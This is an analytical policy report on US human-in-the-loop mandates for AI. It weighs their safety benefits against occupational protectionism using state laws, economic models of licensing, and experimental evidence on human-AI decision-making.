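# Human-review requirements for AI: how to tell protection from protectionism

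## What is a human-review mandate, and who can gain from one?

A human-review mandate, often called a "human-in-the-loop mandate", is a legal duty to have a person approve, supervise, perform or be able to reverse a task that an AI system could do. US states have recently imposed such duties on health insurers, employers, therapists and lawyers, and older rules of the same kind govern pilots, train crews and surveyors. Supporters say the mandates protect against machine error, while critics suspect that many of them mainly protect the people whose work they require. Two state laws from 2026 show why the text of a mandate rarely settles which side is right.

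Washington's law concerns prior authorization, the approval a health insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), an insurer may use an algorithm to approve a request, but only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may refuse one as medically unnecessary. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The two chambers passed the bill 49 to 0 and 94 to 0.

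From January 1, 2027, Rhode Island law requires grocery stores to run one manual checkout for every three self-service stations, according to the employment law firm Littler. A self-checkout is hardly an AI system, but the law resembles a human-review mandate because it requires a person for a job a machine could do. In the Rhode Island Legislature's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), the sponsors cited elderly customers who struggle with the machines. One sponsor, Representative Megan Cotter, also called the bill "a jobs issue". The governor signed it at the offices of the grocery workers' union, UFCW, which also cited shoplifting at self-checkouts as a reason for the law (UFCW, 2026).

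Washington's SB 5395 and Rhode Island's law don't divide neatly into a safety law and a jobs law. The Washington State Medical Association, WSMA (2026), developed SB 5395 with the state hospital association and a surgeons' group. Physicians and hospitals earn money when insurers approve care, so a rule that makes care easier to approve and harder to refuse benefits them, and it may benefit patients just as much. Supporters of the bill cited doctors at the insurer Cigna, who denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee*, 2026). That is odd support for a rule that requires only human review, because doctors were already reviewing those claims. Rhode Island's law, which is openly concerned with jobs, also requires an accessible self-checkout station for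 disabled shoppers.

### Licenses, incumbents and rent

Washington's statute calls for a licensed professional "working within their scope of practice". *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines an occupational license as a credential from a government agency that gives its holder legal authority to do a specific job. About 20% of US workers hold one. Scope of practice means the tasks that the law lets a licensed occupation perform, and under whose supervision. A mandate that uses the phrase therefore adopts every boundary that state law already draws between physicians, nurses and pharmacists.

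Unauthorized practice is doing work reserved for license holders without having the license. In May 2026, Pennsylvania tried to apply this idea to software by suing Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychiatrist and supplied an invented license number. Because the state is relying on its Medical Practice Act, it can seek an injunction before anyone proves an injury to a patient, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health wrote.

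Incumbents are the people or firms who already provide a service and would lose business if others, or machines, could provide it. Rent, in the economist's sense, is the part of their income that exists because the law restricts entry and that open competition would remove. US medicine is a plausible case. The economist Timothy Taylor, on the blog Conversable Economist, passes on figures showing that the population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025 while first-year places in the medical schools that grant the MD degree grew by 34%, even though applicants outnumbered places by 2.3 to 1 in 2025. Taylor finds this consistent with rules that keep physicians' pay high as well as their quality. (Consistent is the right word. The figures don't show how much of a doctor's income is rent.)

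### What the laws ask of the person

"Human review" can mean anything from a quick look to an investigation. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) sorts the new laws and bills into four groups.

The simplest mandate requires only human review. Virginia's HB 1642, enacted in 2025, bars AI from making critical criminal-justice decisions without some "human involvement". Kentucky's SB 4, enacted the same year for the public sector, makes review depend on how risky the use is. Khan also points to a loophole in some bills, under which any human review of a document such as a health-care record, however cursory the review, exempts the business from disclosing that it used AI.

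Worker-in-command rules give the worker authority to reject, modify or override the system's output. The federal Right to Override Act, introduced in 2025 and still a bill when Khan wrote in August 2026, would give health workers that power over clinical decision tools. California has enacted a similar law. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists, among the laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, one that lets doctors and other licensed providers use their own professional judgment when AI tools are used in a patient's care.

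Rules in Khan's next group require an independent evaluation by a person, so that the algorithm's score cannot determine the decision. The example is California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed the same day. Before the bill passed, Khan described it as covering hiring and promotion too. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the version that the legislature approved concerns firing and discipline. Under that version, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system, and a person must verify the decision when such a system assists. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news report that the senator's office reposted, adds that a person must corroborate the system's conclusion if the system was the main evaluator.

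The last type of mandate reserves certain tasks for people. Texas's SB 815, enacted in 2025, prohibits the use of algorithms to deny health benefits. Illinois's SB 3702, a 2026 bill on nursing, lists the tasks that AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans and triage.

These groups overlap (SB 5395 both reserves the refusal for a licensed person and prescribes what that person must weigh), and they cover only laws that legislators aimed at recent technology. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, casts wider and lists the roles that US law already reserves for humans:

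- Who may act. Licensing is the strongest form, because a machine cannot qualify. A federal district court upheld North Carolina's position that a drone operator who sells maps and models is surveying, which takes a license.
- Who must be there. US freight trains need two crew members on board, where European countries have gone to one. Rhode Island's checkout ratio belongs here.
- Who decides. Software may summarize the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
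- Who controls the machine. Commercial aircraft need a pilot and a copilot, even though automation does much of the flying.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers supervise their trading algorithms.

These rules are already in force, except the checkout ratio, which starts in 2027, and several are far older than today's AI. Such a rule becomes a human-review mandate once a machine can do the task, without a new vote. In 2026, Idaho and Iowa instead considered bills to license AI systems as medical providers, starting with two-year provisional licenses under state supervision. Both legislatures adjourned without passing the bills, according to Manatt Health.

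### How many states have them

No official register of human-review mandates exists, so the counts come from people who track AI law in general. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. Some of these laws require human review, most often in health care. Manatt Health found more than 280 health care AI bills in the first half of 2026, of which 29, or about one in ten, were signed into law.

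Human-review mandates are most settled in insurance. Manatt Health counted 45 bills on insurers' use of AI and six enacted laws, while Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven, presumably because the two define an AI law differently. Alabama and Minnesota now forbid insurers to deny coverage based on an algorithm alone, and laws in Colorado and Georgia will do the same from January 1, 2027. Mandates for therapy are following. Colorado and Maine let therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary work but bar it from communicating therapeutically with clients or producing treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed.

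Party control is not much of a guide to which states regulate AI. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted some kind of AI law by July. Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington both restricted health insurers.

### The union case and the deregulatory case

Khan writes that unions and labor advocates regard human-in-the-loop provisions as a vital protection against job loss. They also argue that a worker whose judgment gives way to an algorithm's can lose skill, then authority, and eventually pay, even if the job survives. That worker may also take the blame for what the system does, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Unions also insist that front-line workers have instincts that go beyond the data a system receives. Khan worries most about the hollow mandate, which lets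 a business assure the public that a human is involved while that human merely watches automated decisions go by. Khan proposes a stronger rule that would include a real right to override the machine and would be introduced sector by sector, with union contracts as a template.

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, argues that legal permission limits AI more than intelligence does across much of the economy. Mark Zuckerberg had imagined a world in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, and Rinehart asks what good that is when a human lawyer has to file the motion. (Individuals may file for themselves in US courts, so the example fits best where a client wants someone else to do it.) Licensing covers around a fifth of jobs and interlocks with other roles reserved for humans, so removing one requirement may well leave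 the next in place. Each new mandate extends what Rinehart calls "systemic human privilege". On this view, how courts and legislatures treat that privilege will determine how deeply AI changes the economy.

Slivinski (2025), in *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, criticizes states for often handing enforcement to boards of industry insiders, who have a strong financial incentive to keep competitors out.

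Despite their different politics, Khan and Rinehart both describe a person whom the law keeps in place with almost nothing to do. Khan thinks someone has made a good rule meaningless, while Rinehart thinks the rule is working as written. Much of their disagreement depends on how often that person catches an error, which neither essay measures.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The standard explanation of how a rule like this gets enough votes comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who was running the staff of the Federal Trade Commission in 1983. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* is named for laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want them too, because their legal competitors have to close on Sundays. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers put some of their profits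 into politics. In Yandle's later version of the theory, the bootleggers can also count on the Baptists to monitor enforcement.

Yandle's later paper, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), makes the more useful observation that the self-interested party cares about a rule's details. Bootleggers would never support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they want less competition and the ban would cost them customers. Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, since the rule took away the advantage of their cleaner western rivals. A limit on emissions would have let each plant find its own cheapest way to comply. Yandle treats a rule that requires a technology instead of a result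 as a clue to such a coalition.

The same clue applies to AI. A law that requires a licensed professional to make the decision prescribes an input, and whoever sells that input has reason to prefer it to a law that caps the rate of wrongful refusals. Under a cap, the insurer could use physicians, nurses, software or some mixture. Legislators may prefer the first kind of law for an innocent reason, since Yandle also observed that simple, uniform rules are easier to enforce. Washington's law offers mixed evidence of protectionism. Its sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that "only physicians" should have the power to deny care, but the text also allows other licensed professionals to do so, so physicians did not gain exclusive rights to the work.

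California's unions lobbied openly. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labor leaders had told Newsom the fate of nine AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run. Seven of the nine became law. Opponents of a mandate have interests too. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the business lobby CalChamber led the opposition to SB 947, arguing that its definitions were too broad. Employers who want to automate discipline would save money without the law.

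The theory is a weak test because it fits nearly everything. Yandle concedes that once one knows the pattern, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". The theory explains how a rule passes but doesn't show whether the Baptists were right.

Carollo and colleagues have the best evidence on the mixture of motives, from a database of licensing laws for more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Occupations in which mistakes do more harm to consumers were more likely to need a license, and states tended to license them earlier, as one would expect if legislators cared about the public. The evidence of self-interest is just as clear. In nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Markets under more competitive pressure were also more likely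 to become regulated, a result the economists found by using the settlement patterns and trades of European immigrants to isolate outside increases in the number of competitors. Over time, licensing spread to work where the safety argument is weaker, and states seldom repealed it.

If both motives usually lie behind the same statute, finding one does not rule out the other, and neither shows what the statute accomplishes. A sincere rule can fail and a self-interested one can still help people. Requiring a doctor's signature would not have prevented the 1.2-second denials, while an elderly shopper may be glad of the staffed lane that a cashiers' union wanted. Purpose and effect therefore need to be examined separately, and effect is more useful because it leaves records. In the rest of this report, a protectionist mandate is one whose main measurable effect is to preserve incumbents' work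 or income, whatever its stated purpose. Whether saving jobs can justify a mandate by itself is a separate question. Knowing who lobbied for a rule still helps, since it suggests whose income to look at. For SB 5395, the deciding facts would be how many wrongful refusals the licensed reviewers prevent compared with software alone, and what their time costs.

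## When does a human reviewer reduce harm on balance?

A reviewer reduces harm by correcting the AI's mistakes. But the reviewer will sometimes overrule the AI when it was right, and the reviewer's time costs money. The higher price or longer wait may also lead some people to go without the service. A human-review mandate does good on balance only if the benefit of the corrections outweighs these harms and costs.

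### Adding it up

Suppose that software decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions, and that a state requires a physician to check each decision before it takes effect. Compared with letting the software decide alone, the yearly net benefit of the requirement is

B = N[e·d·L − (1−e)·f·L′ − c] − q·h

- N is the number of decisions the physician reviews.
- e is the AI's error rate, and d is the share of its errors that the physician corrects. Each correction avoids a harm worth L.
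- f is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the physician spoils, with a harm of L′ each time.
- c is the cost of one review, meaning what the physician's time would be worth in other work.
- q is the number of people who go unserved because review raises the price or the delay, and h is what each of them loses.

In this invented example, the physician reviews 10,000 decisions a year, corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions. Each uncorrected error and each wrong change causes $2,000 of harm. Each review costs $15, and 500 people go unserved at a loss of $100 each. The table shows the calculation for AIs with error rates of 4% and 2%.

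| | AI wrong in 4% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 200, worth +$400,000 | 100, worth +$200,000 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 96, costing −$192,000 | 98, costing −$196,000 |
| Physicians' time | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| People unserved | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Net benefit (B) | +$8,000 | −$196,000 |

The physician performs equally well in both columns, but the better AI leaves fewer errors to correct while the other costs stay the same. The break-even error rate is (f·L′ + c + q·h/N) ÷ (d·L + f·L′), which here comes to $40 ÷ $1,020, or about 3.9%. So a law that protects patients when it passes could, as AI improves, waste money a few years later.

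It's tempting to blame the result on the physician's pay, but f matters as much. If the physician never spoiled a correct decision, the break-even rate would drop to 2%. If the physician instead worked for free and nobody went unserved, it would drop to about the same level. Below that, even free review would add more mistakes than it removed. (Only experiments can supply real values of d and f.)

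### When one kind of error is worse

The example treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, which is rarely true. If an AI error does $10,000 of harm and a spoiled decision does $2,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.8%, and the physician is worth having even beside a very accurate AI. If the two harms are swapped, the rate rises to about 11%. Two sides can therefore agree on how often the AI is wrong and still disagree about a mandate because they assign different values to L and L′.

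The harms also determine whether the reviewer's knowledge is useful. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that consulting a person has value only if the person's report would change the best action. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 30% and a radiologist's reading would raise it to 60%. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, doctors should treat above 50%, so the reading changes the decision. If a missed case is five times worse, they should treat above about 17%, so they would treat even without the reading. If a false alarm is five times worse, the threshold is about 83%, so they wouldn't treat even with the reading.

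Shah and colleagues tested this with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, each of whom read images for five conditions, giving 25 pairings of reader and task. The readings improved the model's predictions considerably. When a false alarm and a missed diagnosis were equally harmful, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision in all 25 pairings. When a false alarm was five times worse, the readings had no value for any decision in 18 of the 25. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the best action stayed the same 97% of the time. These estimates assume that someone combines the reading with the model's output correctly, so real reviewers would probably do worse. A profession's claim to know things that the AI doesn't can therefore be true even when its review is worthless for the decision at hand.

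### The reviewer changes too

The table holds d and c fixed while e falls, which probably makes the mandate look better than it is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the physician's catch rate fell from 50% to 30% as errors became rarer, the break-even rate would rise from 3.9% to about 6.5% while the AI's error rate was falling.

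The pay needed to keep reviewers consistently vigilant also rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable, according to work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends the result by showing that if pay depends only on whether the final answer is right, the cost of keeping a reviewer trying grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

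Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $10 of effort and catches half the errors. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, careful checking makes the final answer right only two more times in a hundred, so the bonus for a right answer must be at least $500 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 0.4% of the time, the bonus must be at least $5,000. Other pay schemes can avoid this problem, and the paper designs some. A statute that requires a reviewer but leaves the pay to the employer does not ensure that anyone will spend that money.

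Reviewing fewer cases can help. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports the researcher Moehring's suggestion that organizations automate the decisions where the AI is confident and send people the harder ones. Suppose the AI that is wrong 2% of the time can flag 2,000 decisions that contain 150 of its 200 errors. If the physician reviews only those, and the number of people unserved falls proportionally, to 100, B is +$73,000, against −$196,000 for reviewing everything. A mandate that covers every case forbids this approach. The approach depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, which someone would have to check, perhaps by sending physicians a random sample of the unflagged decisions.

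Better accuracy doesn't always reduce total harm. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half. That increase is a reason to care about the remaining errors, but it doesn't by itself make reviewing each application worthwhile, and the same number of reviewers would have three times as many to check.

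### Who gets the fee

Suppose the physician charges $40 for a review that takes $15 worth of time, because the law lets nobody else do it. The extra $25 is rent, a transfer from the patient to the physician. Since B adds up everyone's gains and losses, the transfer cancels out. Hahn and Hird, in *The Costs and Benefits of Regulation*, found that earlier estimates of the cost of economic regulation were probably too high because they counted transfers of this kind as losses, though the real efficiency cost was still large. A reviewer's high fees therefore don't show that a mandate is wasteful.

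But the rent affects other parts of the sum, because a higher price turns more people away. If the $40 fee raised the number unserved from 500 to 1,000, the small gain in the table's first column would become a loss of $42,000.

The rent also gives physicians a reason to defend the law. At $25 on each of 10,000 reviews, they have $250,000 a year at stake, whether the AI is wrong 4% of the time or 2%. Each patient has only $25 at stake, too little to make lobbying worthwhile. Lobbying also uses up resources. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), criticizing a plan to weight some people's gains more heavily in judging federal rules, argued that the winners and losers would spend as much defending their interests as the transfer was worth. That is probably exaggerated in most cases, but some of the $250,000 would go to lawyers and campaign staff whose work makes no prescription safer.

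### Compared with what?

The calculations so far compare the physician with software working alone. But the comparator, meaning what would happen without the mandate, could also be care from another kind of provider or no service at all.

A second comparison can test whether the reviewer needs to be a physician, rather than whether a reviewer is needed at all. Suppose pharmacists could do the check, correcting 45% of the AI's errors where physicians correct 50%. They spoil the same 1% of its correct answers, cost $5 a review, and leave 200 people unserved. With the AI that is wrong 4% of the time, pharmacist review yields a net benefit of $98,000. Physician review is still worth $8,000 more than the software alone, but requiring a physician instead of allowing pharmacists now costs the public $90,000 a year.

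When a mandate comes attached to a permission, the reviewed service should be compared with no service. A state that has never let software renew prescriptions might allow it on condition that a physician approves each decision. Repealing that law would bring back the old ban, and patients who can't get an appointment would have no service. If all 10,000 patients were in that position, and the unreviewed service were worth $100 to each of them (the same figure as h), the reviewed service would be worth $1,058,000 a year compared with no service. The law as a whole would then do a lot of good, though the condition might still be a bad one.

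Advocates tend to choose the comparison that favors their side. Someone defending a mandate compares the reviewed AI with an unsupervised one, while someone attacking it may compare a cheap AI with having no doctor at all. Both can be right about different patients, since a person with a family physician and a person without insurance would act differently if the mandate were removed. A fair estimate of the mandate's effect therefore requires knowing how many people are in each group.

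### Why a law, if review is worth it?

A government may not need to require review even when B is large and positive. If patients could see how often each renewal service made mistakes, they would pay more for physician review whenever it was worth the price, and the company would hire the physician without a mandate. An economic case for a mandate has to include a reason why this wouldn't happen.

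Sometimes the people harmed aren't the ones choosing. An insurer picks its own software and reviewers, but the patient suffers from a wrongful refusal. A better-known problem is that buyers often can't judge quality. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) illustrates this with used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them, and the average quality of cars for sale falls.

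In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland asked whether a minimum quality standard could repair such a market. In his model, as the blog Healthcare Economist describes it, all sellers get the same price, which depends on average quality, and the best sellers stay out because they can earn more elsewhere. A standard removes the worst sellers, so average quality rises, buyers will pay more, and some of the better sellers return. But removing sellers also reduces supply, and beyond some point a stricter standard does more harm than good. The standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, they would keep buying at a higher price, and quality is cheap to supply. Prescription renewals plausibly meet the first two conditions. The third depends on the reviewer, since physicians are expensive.

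Researchers still dispute how general the result is. In Leland's main case, at least a little licensing always helps. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that these markets tend to go wrong but showed that the conclusion fails if higher-quality suppliers have lower opportunity costs, because then the best sellers have no reason to stay away.

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, studied a rule closer to a human-review mandate. In Shapiro's model, licensing sets a minimum for an input, the seller's training, rather than for the quality of the service. Such a rule tends to help buyers who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't. It may raise total welfare if buyers can't observe the training. If they can, it leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. Similarly, if a state audited renewal software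 and published its error rates, that would remove much of the case for requiring a physician, at least for patients able to use the information. Certification, which tells buyers who is qualified and lets them choose, is the usual compromise. Healthcare Economist reports that Leland thought it would probably do better than licensing. Shapiro was less sure, because sellers may overspend on credentials to stand out.

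Leland and Shapiro assumed that new suppliers enter when the price rises. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, skill is scarce and a higher price can't create more of it. Before any regulation, buyers pay less because they might be dealing with a charlatan. A standard removes some charlatans and the price rises to match, which alone would leave buyers no worse off. But the standard also reduces competition, so the price rises further and buyers lose. Skilled sellers gain, which Berk and van Binsbergen think likely explains why trade groups lobby for high standards. Physicians' time fits this model better than Leland's because medical school places have grown so slowly. A human-review mandate covering millions of routine decisions would draw on that limited time.

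*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) is the best attempt to measure the balance of benefit and harm for licensing in general. It compares occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians and electricians. Licensing raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Buyers valued the licensed service more, but not enough to prevent an overall loss of about 12% of the value that the occupation creates. The higher wage covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training, so much of it wasn't rent.

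This result doesn't carry over to physicians and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Extrapolating to those occupations, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing raises what buyers will pay by 50%, enough to make it a net gain. That extrapolation is shaky because no state offers an unlicensed comparison. It also concerns who may provide a service, not whether the license holder adds anything by checking a machine.

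### When the sellers set the standard

Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because it gains from the higher price and doesn't bear the losses of customers who go without. This warning matters more for mandates than his main result does.

Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model of lobbying. Regulation goes too far whenever meeting the requirement costs the professional association's members less than it costs the average worker, even where some regulation is worthwhile. This difference is common in licensing, where new laws often exempt people already in the trade from some or all of the requirements. It is as large as it can be with AI review, because physicians already hold the license the mandate requires and software can't get one. But professions in the model also profit from rules that buyers value, so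 a lobby has some incentive to ask for review that works.

The evidence on licensing is mixed, as these models would suggest. Cox and Foster, in a report for the Federal Trade Commission, found that licensing can protect health and safety but frequently raises prices, and that many restrictions don't appear to improve quality. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that fights licensing in court, includes a table of studies in its *Appendix C*. One found that early midwife licensing reduced deaths among mothers, and another found that a stricter education rule for accountants made no difference to their quality. Kleiner (2015), in *Reforming occupational licensing policies*, proposed that state agencies do a cost-benefit analysis before adding any new license. For a human-review mandate, the analysis would need to cover which profession should do the review as well as whether review is needed,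 because a mandate can set too high a standard by requiring a physician where a pharmacist would do.

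## Does a person checking a machine's decisions prevent harm?

In experiments, reviewers who are better at the task than the machine usually correct more errors than they introduce, and the rest usually do the opposite. There is less evidence from systems in use. It includes two welfare scandals, in which agencies took people out of the process, and a Swedish cancer-screening trial that cut human readings by almost half without apparent harm.

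### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many review mandates require.

The results are in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which lets researchers compare experiments that use different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Each side of the debate over mandates can cite one of these results. The first helps a hospital decide whether to give its doctors AI. A legislature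 deciding whether to require doctors to check an AI's decisions usually needs to compare doctors using AI with AI alone.

Much of that comparison depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a team that ran the same design on several tasks, each time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. So in the bird task, participants corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred cases. In the hotel task, they got at least four cases per hundred wrong that the AI had right, and more than four if they corrected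 any of its errors.

AI has improved a lot since 2023, so a reviewer now probably lowers the average score on more tasks. But an average score usually ignores how much harm each kind of error does. The experiments' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the pooled effect of −0.23 is weak evidence about any particular law.

The kind of work also matters. The loss was clear when people chose among set options (g = −0.27), and most mandates cover decisions of that kind, such as refusing a claim or firing a worker. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. A lawyer revising an AI's draft may therefore add more than an official approving its decisions. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only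 three of the experiments assigned some sub-tasks to the AI and others to people in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

Researchers have studied radiologists more closely than other professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, hospitals should assign most cases either to a radiologist alone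 or to the AI alone.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A reviewer may do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Detroit police made the second mistake when they arrested a man solely because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. In London, police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

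*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is a well-known critique of human-review policies. It compares what 41 policy documents, 23 of them bills or laws, require of people with research on what people can do. The weakest policies restrict only decisions based "solely" on automation, so an official can comply by approving the algorithm's decisions without reviewing them. Others protect an official's discretion to overrule the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. None of them defines the term, but they broadly expect the overseer to understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it. Green concluded that people can't reliably do any of this.

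Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Showing people how an algorithm works can make them worse at spotting its errors, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but this evidence suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Some of the bias may also be sensible. A reviewer with a long queue who has seen the software get 96% of cases right will save a lot of time by trusting it, and will seldom be wrong.

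Reviewers also err in the opposite direction. US judges often override algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, frequently to detain someone the algorithm would release. They often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts these overrides as evidence that discretion makes outcomes worse. The racial disparity is hard to defend, but the extra detention is harder to assess, because a judge may be weighing factors the score omits. A judge who considers a violent crime by one released defendant worse than several needless detentions will also sometimes overrule an accurate score.

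Green's larger worry is that ineffective review makes bad algorithms seem legitimate. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by influencing it, so a score allowed only to confirm a judge's existing view is useless.

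Green's critique surveys other people's research, so it gives no overall figure for how often reviewers catch errors. It includes a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that helps them screen reports of abuse and neglect. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it could use an algorithm.

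*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task, used as a stand-in for the job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying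 on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The professionals may have mostly ignored the AI rather than shown automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues report that they took its advice in only 55% of cases, and with two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the AI entirely would agree with it about half the time. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) described them as having "largely ignored" the advice.

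Pay complicates the result further, because the professionals earned more when the people they chose performed better, and the discriminatory model was the more accurate of the two (about 91% against 85%). In interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The results may therefore reflect incentives as much as attention, and reviewers who earn more for choosing strong performers are a poor safeguard against discrimination that seems to help them do so.

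### Michigan's fraud software

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. In some cases the software decided alone, and in others it opened a case and referred it to an investigator. The agency later re-examined 62,784 penalties that people had not appealed. According to its announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. (The more famous figure of 93%, which the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats, comes from an earlier review of only some cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).)

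If the investigators had done no better than the software, the agency would have reversed about 9,300 more of their findings. This is the reading most favorable to human review, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Nobody assigned the cases at random. The Associated Press (2017) reported on a class-action lawsuit alleging that the software sent questions to online accounts that claimants never looked at. Claimants who never replied may have been more likely to get an automatic decision, in which case the software would have decided the cases of the people the agency knew least about. The staff cases included "contact with the claimant", so the figures can't separate the benefit of having a person decide from the benefit of talking to the claimant.

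In most reversals, the claimant had still received benefits without being entitled to them, but hadn't intended fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions. But the figures include only people the agency penalized and leave out anyone an investigator cleared, which makes the investigators look worse than they were.

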